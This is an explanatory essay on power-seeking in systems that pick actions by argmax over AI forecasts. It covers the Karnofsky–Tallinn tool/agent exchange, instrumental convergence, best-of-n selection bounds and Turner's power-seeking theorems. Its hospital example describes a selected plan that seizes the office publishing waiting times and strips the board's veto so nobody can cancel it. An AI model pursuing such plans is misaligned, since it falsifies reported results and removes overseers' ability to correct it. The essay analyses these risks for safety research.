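# Candidate action sets and power-seeking in systems that choose actions by AI forecast

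## How a forecaster becomes a decision-maker

A predictive model takes in data and estimates something not yet known, such as whether it will rain or how many claims an insurer will receive. People read the estimates and decide whether to act on them. It takes very little to automate that decision. If a model can estimate the consequences of actions nobody has taken yet, someone can list several actions, get a forecast for each, and have a computer carry out the one with the best forecast. The combined system makes decisions, although the model inside it is unchanged.

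One proposal for keeping very capable AI safe is to build systems that only predict and to leave the acting to humans. If a few lines of code can turn a predictor into a system that acts, the proposal protects less than it seems to. People who worry about such AI particularly fear plans that gain power, meaning plans that work partly because they put someone or something beyond the reach of the people who could have stopped them. The obvious remedy is to have the system choose from a short list of actions, either a few options that people wrote or a handful of samples. Whether this works depends on which part of the system causes the problem.

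### The loop

Systems that choose actions by AI forecast use a *conditional predictor*, a model that forecasts what would happen if someone took a given action. For example, it could forecast a hospital's average wait next year if the hospital opens a second triage desk in January, whereas an ordinary forecast would estimate the wait without supposing any particular action.

A forecast of what will happen if a hospital opens a second triage desk is ambiguous. Suppose that in past records, hospitals mostly opened a second desk when their emergency departments were already overwhelmed. A model that treats the new desk as evidence of an overwhelmed department will forecast long waits. The managers want to know how the desk would affect their own hospital as it stands today. A predictor is only fit for choosing actions if it forecasts the effects of those actions.

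Around the predictor goes a loop with three steps:

1. Collect a set *A* of actions.
2. For each action *a* in *A*, compute a number *f(a)*, the forecast of how well things go if someone takes *a*.
3. Take the action *a\** in *A* for which *f(a\*)* is at least as high as *f(a)* for every other *a* in *A*.

The number *f(a)* is the action's *score*. The set *A* is the *candidate set*, which includes every action the system scores, whether or not a person sees it. The rule in step 3 is the *argmax*, short for "argument of the maximum".

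Two facts follow from the definitions alone. The action that comes out must have been in the set that went in, so the argmax cannot return a plan that no source put forward. And if someone adds candidates to the set, the top score either stays where it was or goes up. (It is the top forecast that goes up. The result in the world may not follow, because forecasts contain errors.)

### A hospital group picks a plan

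Suppose a hospital group wants the shortest possible average waiting time next year and owns a conditional predictor good enough to be worth consulting. A plan's score is the average wait that the predictor forecasts the group will report if it adopts the plan, with fewer minutes counting as a higher score. The group could get its candidates from any of three places:

- (i) three plans written by its managers;
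- (ii) 16 plans sampled from a language model;
- (iii) every plan that fits in 1,000 words.

The first set might hold the second triage desk, a scheme for moving routine follow-ups to the telephone, and a proposal to hire more evening nurses. The second would probably hold similar ideas and perhaps one or two odd ones. The third contains every string of 1,000 words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are about 10^4000 of these, nearly all gibberish. No computer could score them all, so a real system would need a search method that finds high-scoring strings. But the set includes every plan that anyone could describe in 1,000 words, such as one in which the people running the plan take over the office that measures waiting times, then change the group's rules so that the board can no longer cancel the plan.

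That plan would score very well. Suppose the managers' best idea has a forecast of 47 minutes and the takeover has a forecast of 6 (both figures are invented). The second forecast can be accurate even though patients wait as long as they did before, because whoever controls the office controls the published average, and once the board has lost its veto, nobody can put things right before the year ends.

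The group might try to repair this by having the predictor forecast true waiting times instead of published ones. A plan would then gain nothing from capturing the office, but it would still gain from removing the board's veto, because boards sometimes cancel plans and a plan that nobody can cancel is more likely to run its full course. So a plan that really would shorten the queues may score slightly higher if it also removes the veto.

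### Tool and agent

The three steps don't determine what happens to the winning plan. The group's computer could print it for the managers or start sending instructions to staff. Karnofsky (2012) emphasized this difference in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why he did not recommend the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in part that the institute had neglected the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*.

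Under Karnofsky's definitions, an agent and a tool begin with the same instruction: "Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, based on existing data set D." An agent then executes action A. A tool instead summarizes the calculation for its user, showing what A is, which intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also scored high on P. His model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another. Karnofsky thought that listing and scoring actions could be separated from executing one in nearly all existing software, and he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at or above human level in all areas) to have the same structure. He considered it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something,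 and so he saw no reason to expect tricks from it.

As defined, the tool and the agent both run the argmax, and neither definition limits which actions can be considered. Whether people can usefully check what the tool displays is a separate question.

Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier, in a phone call and emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute. The two agreed to publish the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky first described a two-line program that takes in data and a hypothetical action and prints a prediction, which makes it only a conditional predictor. Five days later he sent a fuller sketch of a program that goes through a list called "all possible actions", predicts the outcome of each, computes how much the user would value that outcome, and reports the action with the highest value. This is the loop described above with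 the widest possible candidate set, far wider than the hospital group's 1,000-word set.

Tallinn worried that a predictor could easily be made dangerous. He wrote that someone would only need to connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal, such as one that repeatedly queries the predictor for the best packets of data to send over the internet in order to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless the owner connects the car to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

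On 25 May Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether he would agree that it was "rather trivial to extend" his tool to be a genie or a sovereign by adding a main loop, the "master function", that uses the predictor to maximize an explicit goal. The terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification, in which an oracle answers questions, a genie fulfills wishes and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world.

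Karnofsky answered the next day, "Probably though not definitely". He was unsure because a master function that can only send packets of data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human could. But he thought the counterargument was probably right, that just as humans found ways to kill elephants, a superior intelligence would find ways to overpower humans.

The two men hardly differed on the engineering, but they disagreed about whether people would do it. Near the end of the exchange, Karnofsky attributed their disagreement to philosophy and to intuitions about how people would use such a system. He worried more about a greedy owner using a tool to seize power than about a tool given a crude goal. Tallinn put the probability of Karnofsky's whole scenario below 10%. In that scenario, the first AGI is a tool, its predictions have no side effects, and nobody uses it to build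 another kind of AGI.

On the social question, later arguments favor Tallinn. In a comment on Karnofsky's 2012 post, a system administrator said that he writes programs to answer questions, and once a program does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes an economic argument. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the process more than twice as fast, and a competitor who removes the overseer wins. Gwern's example of this pressure is YouTube, which moved from predicting a viewer's next video to reinforcement learning, a method that learns which recommendations to make from their results.

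### Why very different goals favor the same steps

The plan to disarm the board would help with waiting times because it would help with almost anything the group might ask for, including lower costs, fewer infections or a bigger car park. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different goals favor the same intermediate steps. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting oneself from harm and acquiring resources. He later illustrated the argument with chess in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if the goal is to play good chess, and being switched off means playing none, then the player should try to avoid being switched off. Bostrom (2012) stated the general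 thesis that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because they have instrumental reasons to do so. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes Bostrom as counseling humility about a superintelligence's ends, but not about the means it would use to achieve them. These arguments are informal, but later theorems made parts of them precise under certain conditions.

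The thesis is about agents, which is what Karnofsky objected to. In a passage reproduced in full in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of his critique, he pointed out that Omohundro's paper defines an artificial intelligence as something with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. The definition therefore already contained the premise he disputed. This is a fair reading of the paper, and a conditional predictor does fall outside the definition.

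The argument can still apply to the loop. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, asks which plans would top a very capable tool's list. A plan that people would notice and halt midway achieves little, so it scores badly. Plans score well if nobody can stop them once they are under way, or if nobody would want to until it was too late. Plans that bring users back to the AI repeatedly would also score well, since access to a very capable AI makes most plans go better. "The AI may have no preferences," Armstrong wrote, "but its plans will have preferences" for particular future uses of the AI. This can happen without the AI having any motive, as long as the score depends on success and the list is long enough to contain such plans.

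### Predictor, argmax or set

The predictor has no goal of its own, but a loop built around it can still output a plan to capture the office that does the measuring. The danger can come from only three places.

Tallinn wrote that, of the functions in Karnofsky's sketch, he was "definitely concerned about the prediction_function()", and he later called it a rug that might have all the potential issues swept under it. A system asked a very hard question might, for instance, tap into additional computing resources to answer it. Karnofsky saw no reason for that, since people estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and a computer can evaluate a formula in the same way. Gwern sides with Tallinn, because he thinks a sufficiently intelligent tool will contain search processes and planners of its own, which may hit on dangerous intermediate steps before any human sees a list.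 A commenter under the repost raised a subtler problem. The forecast could be of what happens if humans carry out the action, or of what happens if *this computation outputs* the action, and the two can differ because publishing a forecast itself has effects. Shortening the list of actions removes none of these worries, since a predictor could do harm in the course of predicting even if it scored only three plans.

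If we grant Karnofsky's point for now and assume a predictor that only computes accurate forecasts, then the forecast of 6 minutes for the takeover plan is true, and a board that saw it in time would be glad to have it. The argmax looks worse. It selects on score alone, so it will choose a plan that scores a minute better by disarming the board over any number of decent plans. If the group instead drew a plan at random from the 1,000-word set, it would almost certainly get gibberish, which would help no patients but would leave the board in charge.

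But the same argmax looks harmless when applied to the managers' three plans, where it does only what a manager does with a spreadsheet. It cannot select the takeover, because no manager proposed it.

An ordinary chess program maximizes as hard as its hardware allows, but it chooses only among legal moves, and no legal move stops anyone from unplugging it. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it can also choose actions off the board. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, interprets his argument as a claim that AIs of the kind that already exist would threaten anything standing in the way of winning at chess, which would be wrong for an ordinary chess program.

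The candidate set therefore seems decisive, but a short list may not be enough to make the system safe. The managers' list is safe only if none of its three plans contains a clause about the board, and a list of 16 samples comes from a source that nobody has read through. To isolate the effect of the candidate set, we can keep the same argmax and an accurate predictor without goals, and change only the set, from three written plans to 16 samples to everything that fits in 1,000 words. How does the chance that a power-gaining plan ranks first change, and does it depend on the number of candidates or on their source?

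## What makes a set of candidate actions narrow or broad

People who say that a system chooses among "few options" could be counting any of four things. In the hospital example the counts come out far apart:

- How many options a person sees. If the computer scores 16 sampled plans and prints only the winner, the managers see 1.
- How many options the predictor scores. In that case it scores 16. For the set of every plan that fits in 1,000 words, it would have to score about 10^4000.
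- How many different outcomes the scored options can bring about. If 11 of the 16 samples propose a second triage desk in different words, and the other five propose five other things, the 16 plans lead to about 6 outcomes.
- How far selection moves the system from what its source would have proposed anyway. Taking the best of 16 samples can make a plan at most 16 times likelier than it was when the language model proposed it.

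### Five plans from a million

Suppose the group's computer samples a million plans from the language model, scores them all, and shows a manager the five with the best forecasts. She reads all five and picks one. She would see the same number of plans if the computer sampled only five and showed her those.

If the model writes a plan that removes the board's veto once in every 100,000 tries, five plans sampled without scoring will include one about one time in 20,000. A million samples will include about ten, and if losing the veto improves the forecast, such plans could fill all five places on her list. She can still reject them all if she notices the clause about the veto, but the scoring has already determined which plans she sees.

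AlphaCode, which writes programs for coding contests, works on a similar scale. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), it submits only 10 programs per problem, however many it samples. It first discards every program that fails the example tests in the problem statement. This removes about 99% of the samples but can still leave tens of thousands, so the ten submissions may be chosen from a million samples or more. Karnofsky's tool is even more selective, since it reports one action out of "all possible actions".

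The number of options shown is a very poor measure of how broad the search was. The number of actions scored is a much better one, because it distinguishes a search that scored 5 actions from one that scored 1,000,000. It can still overstate or understate breadth.

### Counting outcomes

Most strings in the group's largest set are gibberish, and these count as a single outcome because adopting any of them would change nothing. The set is broad because a tiny fraction of its strings describe plans, including plans that no manager would write. A million rewordings of the telephone follow-up scheme would make a narrower set than three plans, one of which strips the board of its power.

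The number of outcomes depends on how finely someone divides them. Opening a desk on Monday or on Tuesday makes for different outcomes to whoever draws up the staff rota, but probably the same outcome to a patient. For questions about power, the useful way to divide outcomes is by whether the hospital's board can cancel plans.

Samples from a language model may contain fewer different plans than their number suggests. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reviews experiments with instruction-tuned models, which are language models trained further to follow instructions. When asked for a random draw, these models collapsed to one answer, and the collapse widened at every stage of the further training. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on making samples more varied, cites studies in which such models repeated solution patterns on reasoning problems, so drawing more samples helped less. AlphaCode's designers handled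 repetition by grouping programs that behave alike on generated test inputs and submitting one from each group.

### The limit of n

The fourth count starts from the *base distribution*, which gives the probability P(a) that a source, such as a language model with a particular prompt, proposes action a before any selection. *Best-of-n* draws n candidates from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. If Q(a) is the probability that best-of-n returns a, the *density ratio* Q(a)/P(a) is how many times as likely a is after selection as before.

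Best-of-n can return a only if at least one of the n draws was a. Each draw is a with probability P(a). The chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, a fact that mathematicians call the union bound. Therefore

Q(a) ≤ n · P(a).

If the model proposes a certain plan 2% of the time, the chance that best-of-16 adopts it is at most 32%. (The chance that the plan turns up at all is actually 28%, because some batches of 16 contain it more than once.)

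The argument doesn't depend on how the candidates are scored, so it holds even if the forecasts are wrong or an enemy of the hospital picks the winner. The draws don't need to be independent, as long as each one individually follows the base distribution. The argument also applies to groups of actions. If some fraction of the model's plans affect the board's veto, at most 16 times that fraction of best-of-16 choices will, which is reassuring only if the fraction is small.

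The limit can also be calculated for the manager's two lists. If her list is five plain samples, no plan becomes more than 5 times as likely as it was under the model, however she chooses. If her list is the top five of a million samples, the limit is 1,000,000, and it is still 200,000 even if she picks one of the five at random.

Only the highest-scoring plans get near the limit. Assume that no two plans have the same score, and let u be the share of the base distribution that scores lower than a given plan, so a plan that beats 90% of the model's proposals has u = 0.9. The plan wins if it fills one of the n places and the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so its density ratio is n·u^(n−1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses the same form for best-of-n. With 16 samples, a plan at the 99th percentile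 becomes about 14 times more likely than under the base distribution, a plan at the 90th becomes about 3 times more likely, and the median plan becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The size of a plan's lead doesn't matter because the formula depends only on u. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) notes that its training objective likewise depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their magnitude. If the best ordinary plan has a forecast of 47 minutes, a takeover plan gains as much from a forecast of 46 minutes as from one of 6.

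### The average push

The density ratio's maximum describes the plan that selection favors most. The usual measure of the overall strength of selection is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the average of log(Q(a)/P(a)) over the actions that best-of-n returns. Its unit is the *nat* when the logarithm is natural, and it is 0 when selection changes nothing.

For best-of-n without ties, the calculation takes three steps:

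1. The logarithm of the density ratio n·u^(n−1) is log n + (n − 1)·log u.
2. Among the winners, u has the density n·u^(n−1) between 0 and 1, and under that density the average of log u is −1/n.
3. The average of the whole expression is therefore log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Samples (n) | Largest possible density ratio | KL divergence without ties, in nats | Equivalent: draw at random from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
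| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 16% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.27% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 0.00027% |

The last column uses a fact from *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an OpenAI post on optimizing a stand-in for what people want. If someone keeps sampling until a draw lands in a chosen subset, the KL divergence from the original distribution is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. Best-of-16 therefore has the same KL divergence as sampling plans and taking the first one that falls in the top 16%.

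The KL divergence grows slowly with the number of samples. Going from 16 samples to 1,024 takes 64 times the work but only roughly triples the divergence. OpenAI lists this as the main limitation of best-of-n, since it makes the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization. Someone who wants to keep selection weak would count it as an advantage.

### When the formula is exact

For several years researchers treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used it that way for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, when measuring how selection on an imperfect score goes wrong. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound.

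Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, the probability that best-of-n returns the better output rises from one half toward one, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without bound. It overestimates the divergence because it assumes that every draw produces a new output, but drawing the same output again adds no new option to select.

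The size of the error depends on how likely the samples are to repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 480δ for 16 samples. A language model writing 1,000-word hospital plans will hardly ever produce the same text twice. If its most likely plan has a one-in-a-million chance, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats. Repeats are more likely with short factual answers. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the same group found the formula loose at around 20 samples.

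Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gave a second proof, which also covers cases where different outputs share a score. He showed that the formula is exact if there are infinitely many possible outputs, each with its own score, and no single score has a positive probability. No real language model meets that condition, because its possible outputs form a discrete list. Gui and colleagues assume continuity anyway, on the practical grounds that there are so many possible responses, each so improbable, that the true value almost equals the bound. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) also treats it as settled that the formula is an upper bound. When the formula is used as a limit on selection, its error is on the safe side, since the true push is never stronger than the formula gives.

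Whether the formula is exact also depends on what counts as an action. Suppose the model proposes only the triage desk or the telephone scheme, each half the time, in endlessly varied wording. Best-of-16 shifts the distribution over texts by about 1.84 nats, but it can't shift the distribution over the two schemes by more than 0.69, because neither scheme can become more than twice as likely. The number of outcomes therefore also limits how far selection can shift the distribution, and this limit is sometimes much lower than the one set by the number of samples.

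The KL divergence can also jump when the best output is rare. In another of Beirami and colleagues' examples, there are five possible outputs, and the best has a probability of only 1 in 10,000. The KL divergence levels off early at about 1.4 nats, while best-of-n keeps returning the best of the four common outputs. At around 10,000 samples, the rare output starts to appear and the KL divergence climbs toward 9.2 nats. Someone who tested the system with 100 samples would see the curve flatten and have no warning of the later rise.

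Mroueh's proof also connects the average to the maximum. He bounds the Rényi divergences, a family of measures with a parameter called the order. A higher order gives more weight to the largest density ratios. For best-of-16 without ties, order 1 is the KL divergence, 1.84 nats. Order 2 is the logarithm of the average density ratio, 2.11. As the order goes to infinity, the value approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is log 16, or 2.77. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) call the average density ratio "coverage" and use it because it determines how much damage errors in the scores can do.

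### Search without a fixed number of samples

Best-of-n can move only a limited distance from the original distribution because it samples only n actions. The argmax over a whole space puts all its probability on the single best action a\*, however small that action's original probability P(a\*). Its density ratio is 1/P(a\*), and its KL divergence is log(1/P(a\*)).

Suppose the language model gives each successive word of the highest-scoring 1,000-word plan a one-in-ten chance. The model then writes the whole plan with probability 10^−1000, so blind sampling would need around 10^1000 draws to find it. The argmax over the 1,000-word set returns it with certainty, at a KL divergence of about 2,300 nats. Because the set is finite, the most improbable string in it puts a ceiling on the divergence, but that ceiling is far too high to protect anyone, and without a word limit there is no ceiling.

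A stopping rule that looks modest can have the same defect. Beirami and colleagues analyze "rewind-and-repeat", which draws one output at a time until one reaches a set score. If each draw reaches that score with probability w, the procedure takes 1/w draws on average, and its KL divergence from the original output distribution is log(1/w). So if one sampled plan in a million has a forecast under 10 minutes, requesting such a plan produces a divergence of 13.8 nats, even though the computer checks plans one at a time and shows the managers only one.

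In practice, a system searching the largest set would use the scores it had already seen to guide its search. It might take the best plan so far, ask the language model for variations, score those, and repeat. This search is broader than the number of plans scored suggests, because earlier scores have already shifted the distribution that the variations come from. The limit of n therefore holds only within each round, and the limits of successive rounds multiply.

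Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model after each batch of scores, is an extreme case. Gao and colleagues found that its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grew roughly with log n. In OpenAI's experience, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach that divergence.

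Different methods can apply different amounts of selection at the same KL divergence, measured in nats. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because a model can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which adds nats without improving it. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a good deal while adding few nats. The figure of 1.84 nats describes best-of-16 and may not be a safe limit for another method.

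Soft best-of-n can limit the shift from the base distribution even when the number of candidates is unlimited. It draws n candidates and picks one at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the score at a rate β. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that, for a fixed β, the KL divergence from the base distribution has an upper bound that doesn't depend on n. The paper also computes the divergence exactly for a toy model with eight outputs. With β and n held constant, the divergence was small when high-scoring outputs were already common under the base distribution, and much larger when they were rare.

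One could also set the ceiling directly by choosing the distribution with the best average score within a fixed KL budget. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that for long texts this comes close to plain best-of-n, with n equal to e raised to the budget. They assume that each token (a word or piece of one) depends only on a limited stretch of preceding text, and that the score is a sum over neighboring positions. The second assumption fits a penalty for repeated words better than a forecast of waiting times.

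### Plans that people wrote

The managers see 3 options, their three plans. The predictor scores 3, and there are 3 outcomes if the plans really differ. The fourth number can't be calculated because it requires dividing by the probability that the managers would write each plan, which nobody knows.

If the three plans are treated as equally likely draws, the argmax makes the winner 3 times likelier to be chosen than a random pick from the list would, for a KL divergence of log 3, or 1.10 nats. This figure would be the same if one of the plans took over the office that measures waiting times, because it measures only the choice within the list, not how the plans got onto it.

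A meaningful base distribution has to model how often managers like these would write each plan if someone asked them this question. Past proposals from many hospitals might give a rough estimate for common ideas, though hardly for rare ones. If each manager had a different distribution, a version of the union bound would still hold. The chance that the group adopts a given plan is at most the sum of the three managers' chances of writing it. The KL formula wouldn't apply, because managers talk to each other and avoid submitting the same idea twice, so their plans aren't independent draws from one source.

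Managers may also search before submitting a plan. A manager who thinks of 30 ideas and submits the most promising has selected by her own judgment. If she instead types ideas into the predictor and submits the one with the best forecast, she has run the argmax over everything she tried, even though the group's list still has three entries. To find out how broad its candidate set is, the group would have to ask each manager how she arrived at her plan.

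## Why maximizing over many outcomes tends to favor gaining power

Removing the board's veto helps a hospital group that wants short waits, because nobody can then cancel the plan. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that similar reasons exist for almost any goal. Two papers by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and his co-authors try to prove something like this by counting goals.

### Power as average achievable value

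*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Each process has finite sets of states and actions, and probabilities for which state follows when an agent takes a given action in a given state. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each state, and a *policy* chooses an action in every state. With a *discount rate* γ between 0 and 1, a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as one now. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

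In this model the reward function is the goal. Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average how well an agent starting in a given state could do across many of them:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the discounted reward an optimal policy collects starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and gets that reward whatever it does. The fraction in front converts the total into a rate per step. Otherwise, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

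Suppose a robot in a corridor can switch itself off permanently, or enter a room on the left or right that it can never leave. Each room has two spots. In the right-hand room, the robot can stay on either spot forever. In the left-hand room, it can stay on one spot, but if it steps onto the other it must step back. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A robot that is off collects the reward of that one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. A robot on a spot in the right-hand room can choose the better of two rewards, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. On the permanent spot in the left-hand room, its power is between 7/12 and 2/3, and decreases as the future counts for more, because the robot can be on the second spot only every other step.

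Each extra option adds less power than the one before. If a robot can reach any of m spots in one step and stay there, its power is m/(m + 1), which is 0.67 for two spots, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for ninety-nine.

These figures depend on how the rewards were drawn. If the only goal considered gives a reward of 1 in the off state and 0 everywhere else, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim about goals in general that did not depend on one way of drawing rewards.

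### Counting permuted goals

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which number. Each shuffle gives a permuted goal, and they call the whole collection the *orbit* of the original goal.

If a goal makes the left-hand room strictly better than the right-hand room, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of the matching states on the right makes the right-hand room better. The robot can now collect on the right whatever it could have collected on the left. Repeating the swap restores the original goal, so two different goals can never turn into the same one. Each goal in the orbit that favors left therefore has its own partner that favors right, so at least as many permuted goals favor right as favor left. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because the robot can stay on either spot in the right-hand room, a choice the left-hand room doesn't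 offer.

Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote among the goals in the orbit, in which the state with more options wins or ties. This holds for every starting goal, as long as the larger set of possible futures contains a relabeled copy of the smaller one.

Their result about shutdown concerns agents that care about average reward over an unlimited future. Suppose an agent could stay forever in any of 1,000 states, one of which is shutdown, and a goal gives each state a different reward. Shutdown is the best place to end up for one permuted goal in 1,000. The same is true of any other state, including the middle of an empty room. But a robot that would rather end up elsewhere can still pass through the middle of the room, whereas it must avoid shutdown because it could not leave. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts kill the player. Most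 of the reward functions they count are unrelated to the game's score, but most still make it best to avoid dying immediately.

The theorems are narrower than the paper's title suggests, because they cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most goals, and they only conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

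### Rules that do not maximize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that many decision rules weaker than maximizing also tend to favor gaining power. It studies rules that take a parameter, such as a utility function, and then choose among outcomes with some probability. Let A and B be two groups of outcomes. A rule is *retargetable* from A to B if a single swap turns every parameter that makes A the likelier choice into one that makes B the likelier choice. A rule that always picks the same outcome is not retargetable.

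Some rules have n such swaps, which together turn each parameter favoring A into n parameters favoring B, and all the resulting parameters are different. Counting them proves the main theorem, that in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favor B as favor A. This settled a question left open in 2021, when Turner and colleagues suspected that 500 times as many options would mean at least 500 times as many goals.

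In the hospital example, suppose the group could finish the year in any of 50 states if the board keeps its veto and any of 5,000 others if the board loses it (both numbers are invented). If the group could reach any of these states with certainty, at least 100 times as many permuted goals would favor removing the veto as keeping it.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate their theorem with a Pac-Man that can reach three outcomes: death by ghost, a cherry or an apple. If these have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death ranks first in two of the six possible orders, second in two and third in two. The table gives the probability of death under eight rules.

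| Rule | Death ranks first | Death ranks second | Death ranks third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Lowest utility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Uniform random choice | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 1/3 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Quantilizer, top two-thirds | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Best-of-2 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
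| Best-of-16 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00000002 | 1/3 |

A Boltzmann rule picks outcomes with odds that rise exponentially with utility. A satisficing rule picks at random among the outcomes that reach a threshold. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction q of actions by score, in proportion to the base distribution. Here the base distribution is uniform and q is two-thirds.

The best-of-2 row assumes uniform draws with repeats allowed, which gives nine equally likely pairs:

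1. If death ranks first, Pac-Man dies whenever at least one draw is death. That happens in 5 of the 9 pairs.
2. If death ranks second, Pac-Man dies when at least one draw is death and neither is the better fruit. That leaves 3 pairs.
3. If death ranks third, both draws must be death, which is 1 pair.

With k draws, the three probabilities are 1 − (2/3)^k, (2/3)^k − (1/3)^k and (1/3)^k. They add up to 1, so their average is 1/3 for any k. The average is also 1/3 for every rule in the table, because each rule picks the outcome at a given rank with a fixed probability, and death is ranked in each position equally often.

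A small k does not remove the tendency. With k = 1 the goal has no influence, and Pac-Man still survives two times out of three because two of the three outcomes are fruit. The tendency comes from drawing outcomes uniformly, which favors the larger group. A larger k gives the goal more influence on whether Pac-Man survives, but the average survival rate over goals stays the same.

### What the theorem needs

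For best-of-k, the theorem makes three assumptions:

- The k draws are uniform over a finite set C of options. Each option is a *lottery*, meaning a list of outcomes with their probabilities.
- One part of C, called B, contains n copies of another part, called A. This means that n different swaps of outcomes each turn A into some part of B without disturbing the other copies.
- Each of those swaps turns the whole set C into itself, so a swapped option is always another option that is available.

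Pac-Man meets all three conditions because it can reach each outcome with certainty and is equally likely to draw any of them. The quantilizer result also assumes a uniform base distribution, but the safety argument for quantilizers relies on a base distribution in which dangerous actions are rare.

The managers' three plans are unlikely to meet the third condition. Suppose the triage desk has a 70% chance of short waits and a 30% chance of long ones, with the board in charge, while a takeover plan has a 90% chance of short waits and a 10% chance of long ones, with no board. Swapping the outcomes that have a board with the matching ones that don't turns the triage desk into a plan with no board and a 70% chance of short waits, which isn't on the managers' list. Turner and colleagues had already warned that irregular chance events make such symmetry hard to find.

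Even if each of the three plans had one certain outcome, the list would satisfy the conditions without favoring power. The larger group would be whichever kind of plan appears more often on the list. If two plans keep the board's veto and one removes it, the argmax is a plan that keeps the veto for two-thirds of the permuted goals. If all three keep it, no goal can lead to its removal.

Samples from a language model don't meet the first condition, because a model writes some plans far more often than others and many of its texts lead to the same outcome. Suppose that in Pac-Man, a source proposes death 90% of the time and each of the two fruits 5% of the time. Averaged over the six permuted goals, choosing the best of 2 draws picks death 90% of the time. This falls to 54% with 16 draws and to 1/3 with the argmax over all three outcomes. A source that mostly proposes outcomes with little power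 therefore keeps the average choice low in power, but this effect weakens as the number of draws grows.

The number of samples therefore matters only if the source is uneven. The theorem gives no reason to trust a short list drawn uniformly from all possible outcomes, or to distrust one from a source that rarely proposes taking power. Whether a given model is such a source is a factual question that counting outcomes cannot answer.

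### Scoring moves and scoring outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli distinguish rules that are retargetable over actions from rules that are retargetable over outcomes. Their example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player starts in a room full of traps and has five possible moves. If a rule scores the moves themselves, it is more likely to choose one of the other four moves than "down" for at least four times as many permuted rewards as make "down" more likely.

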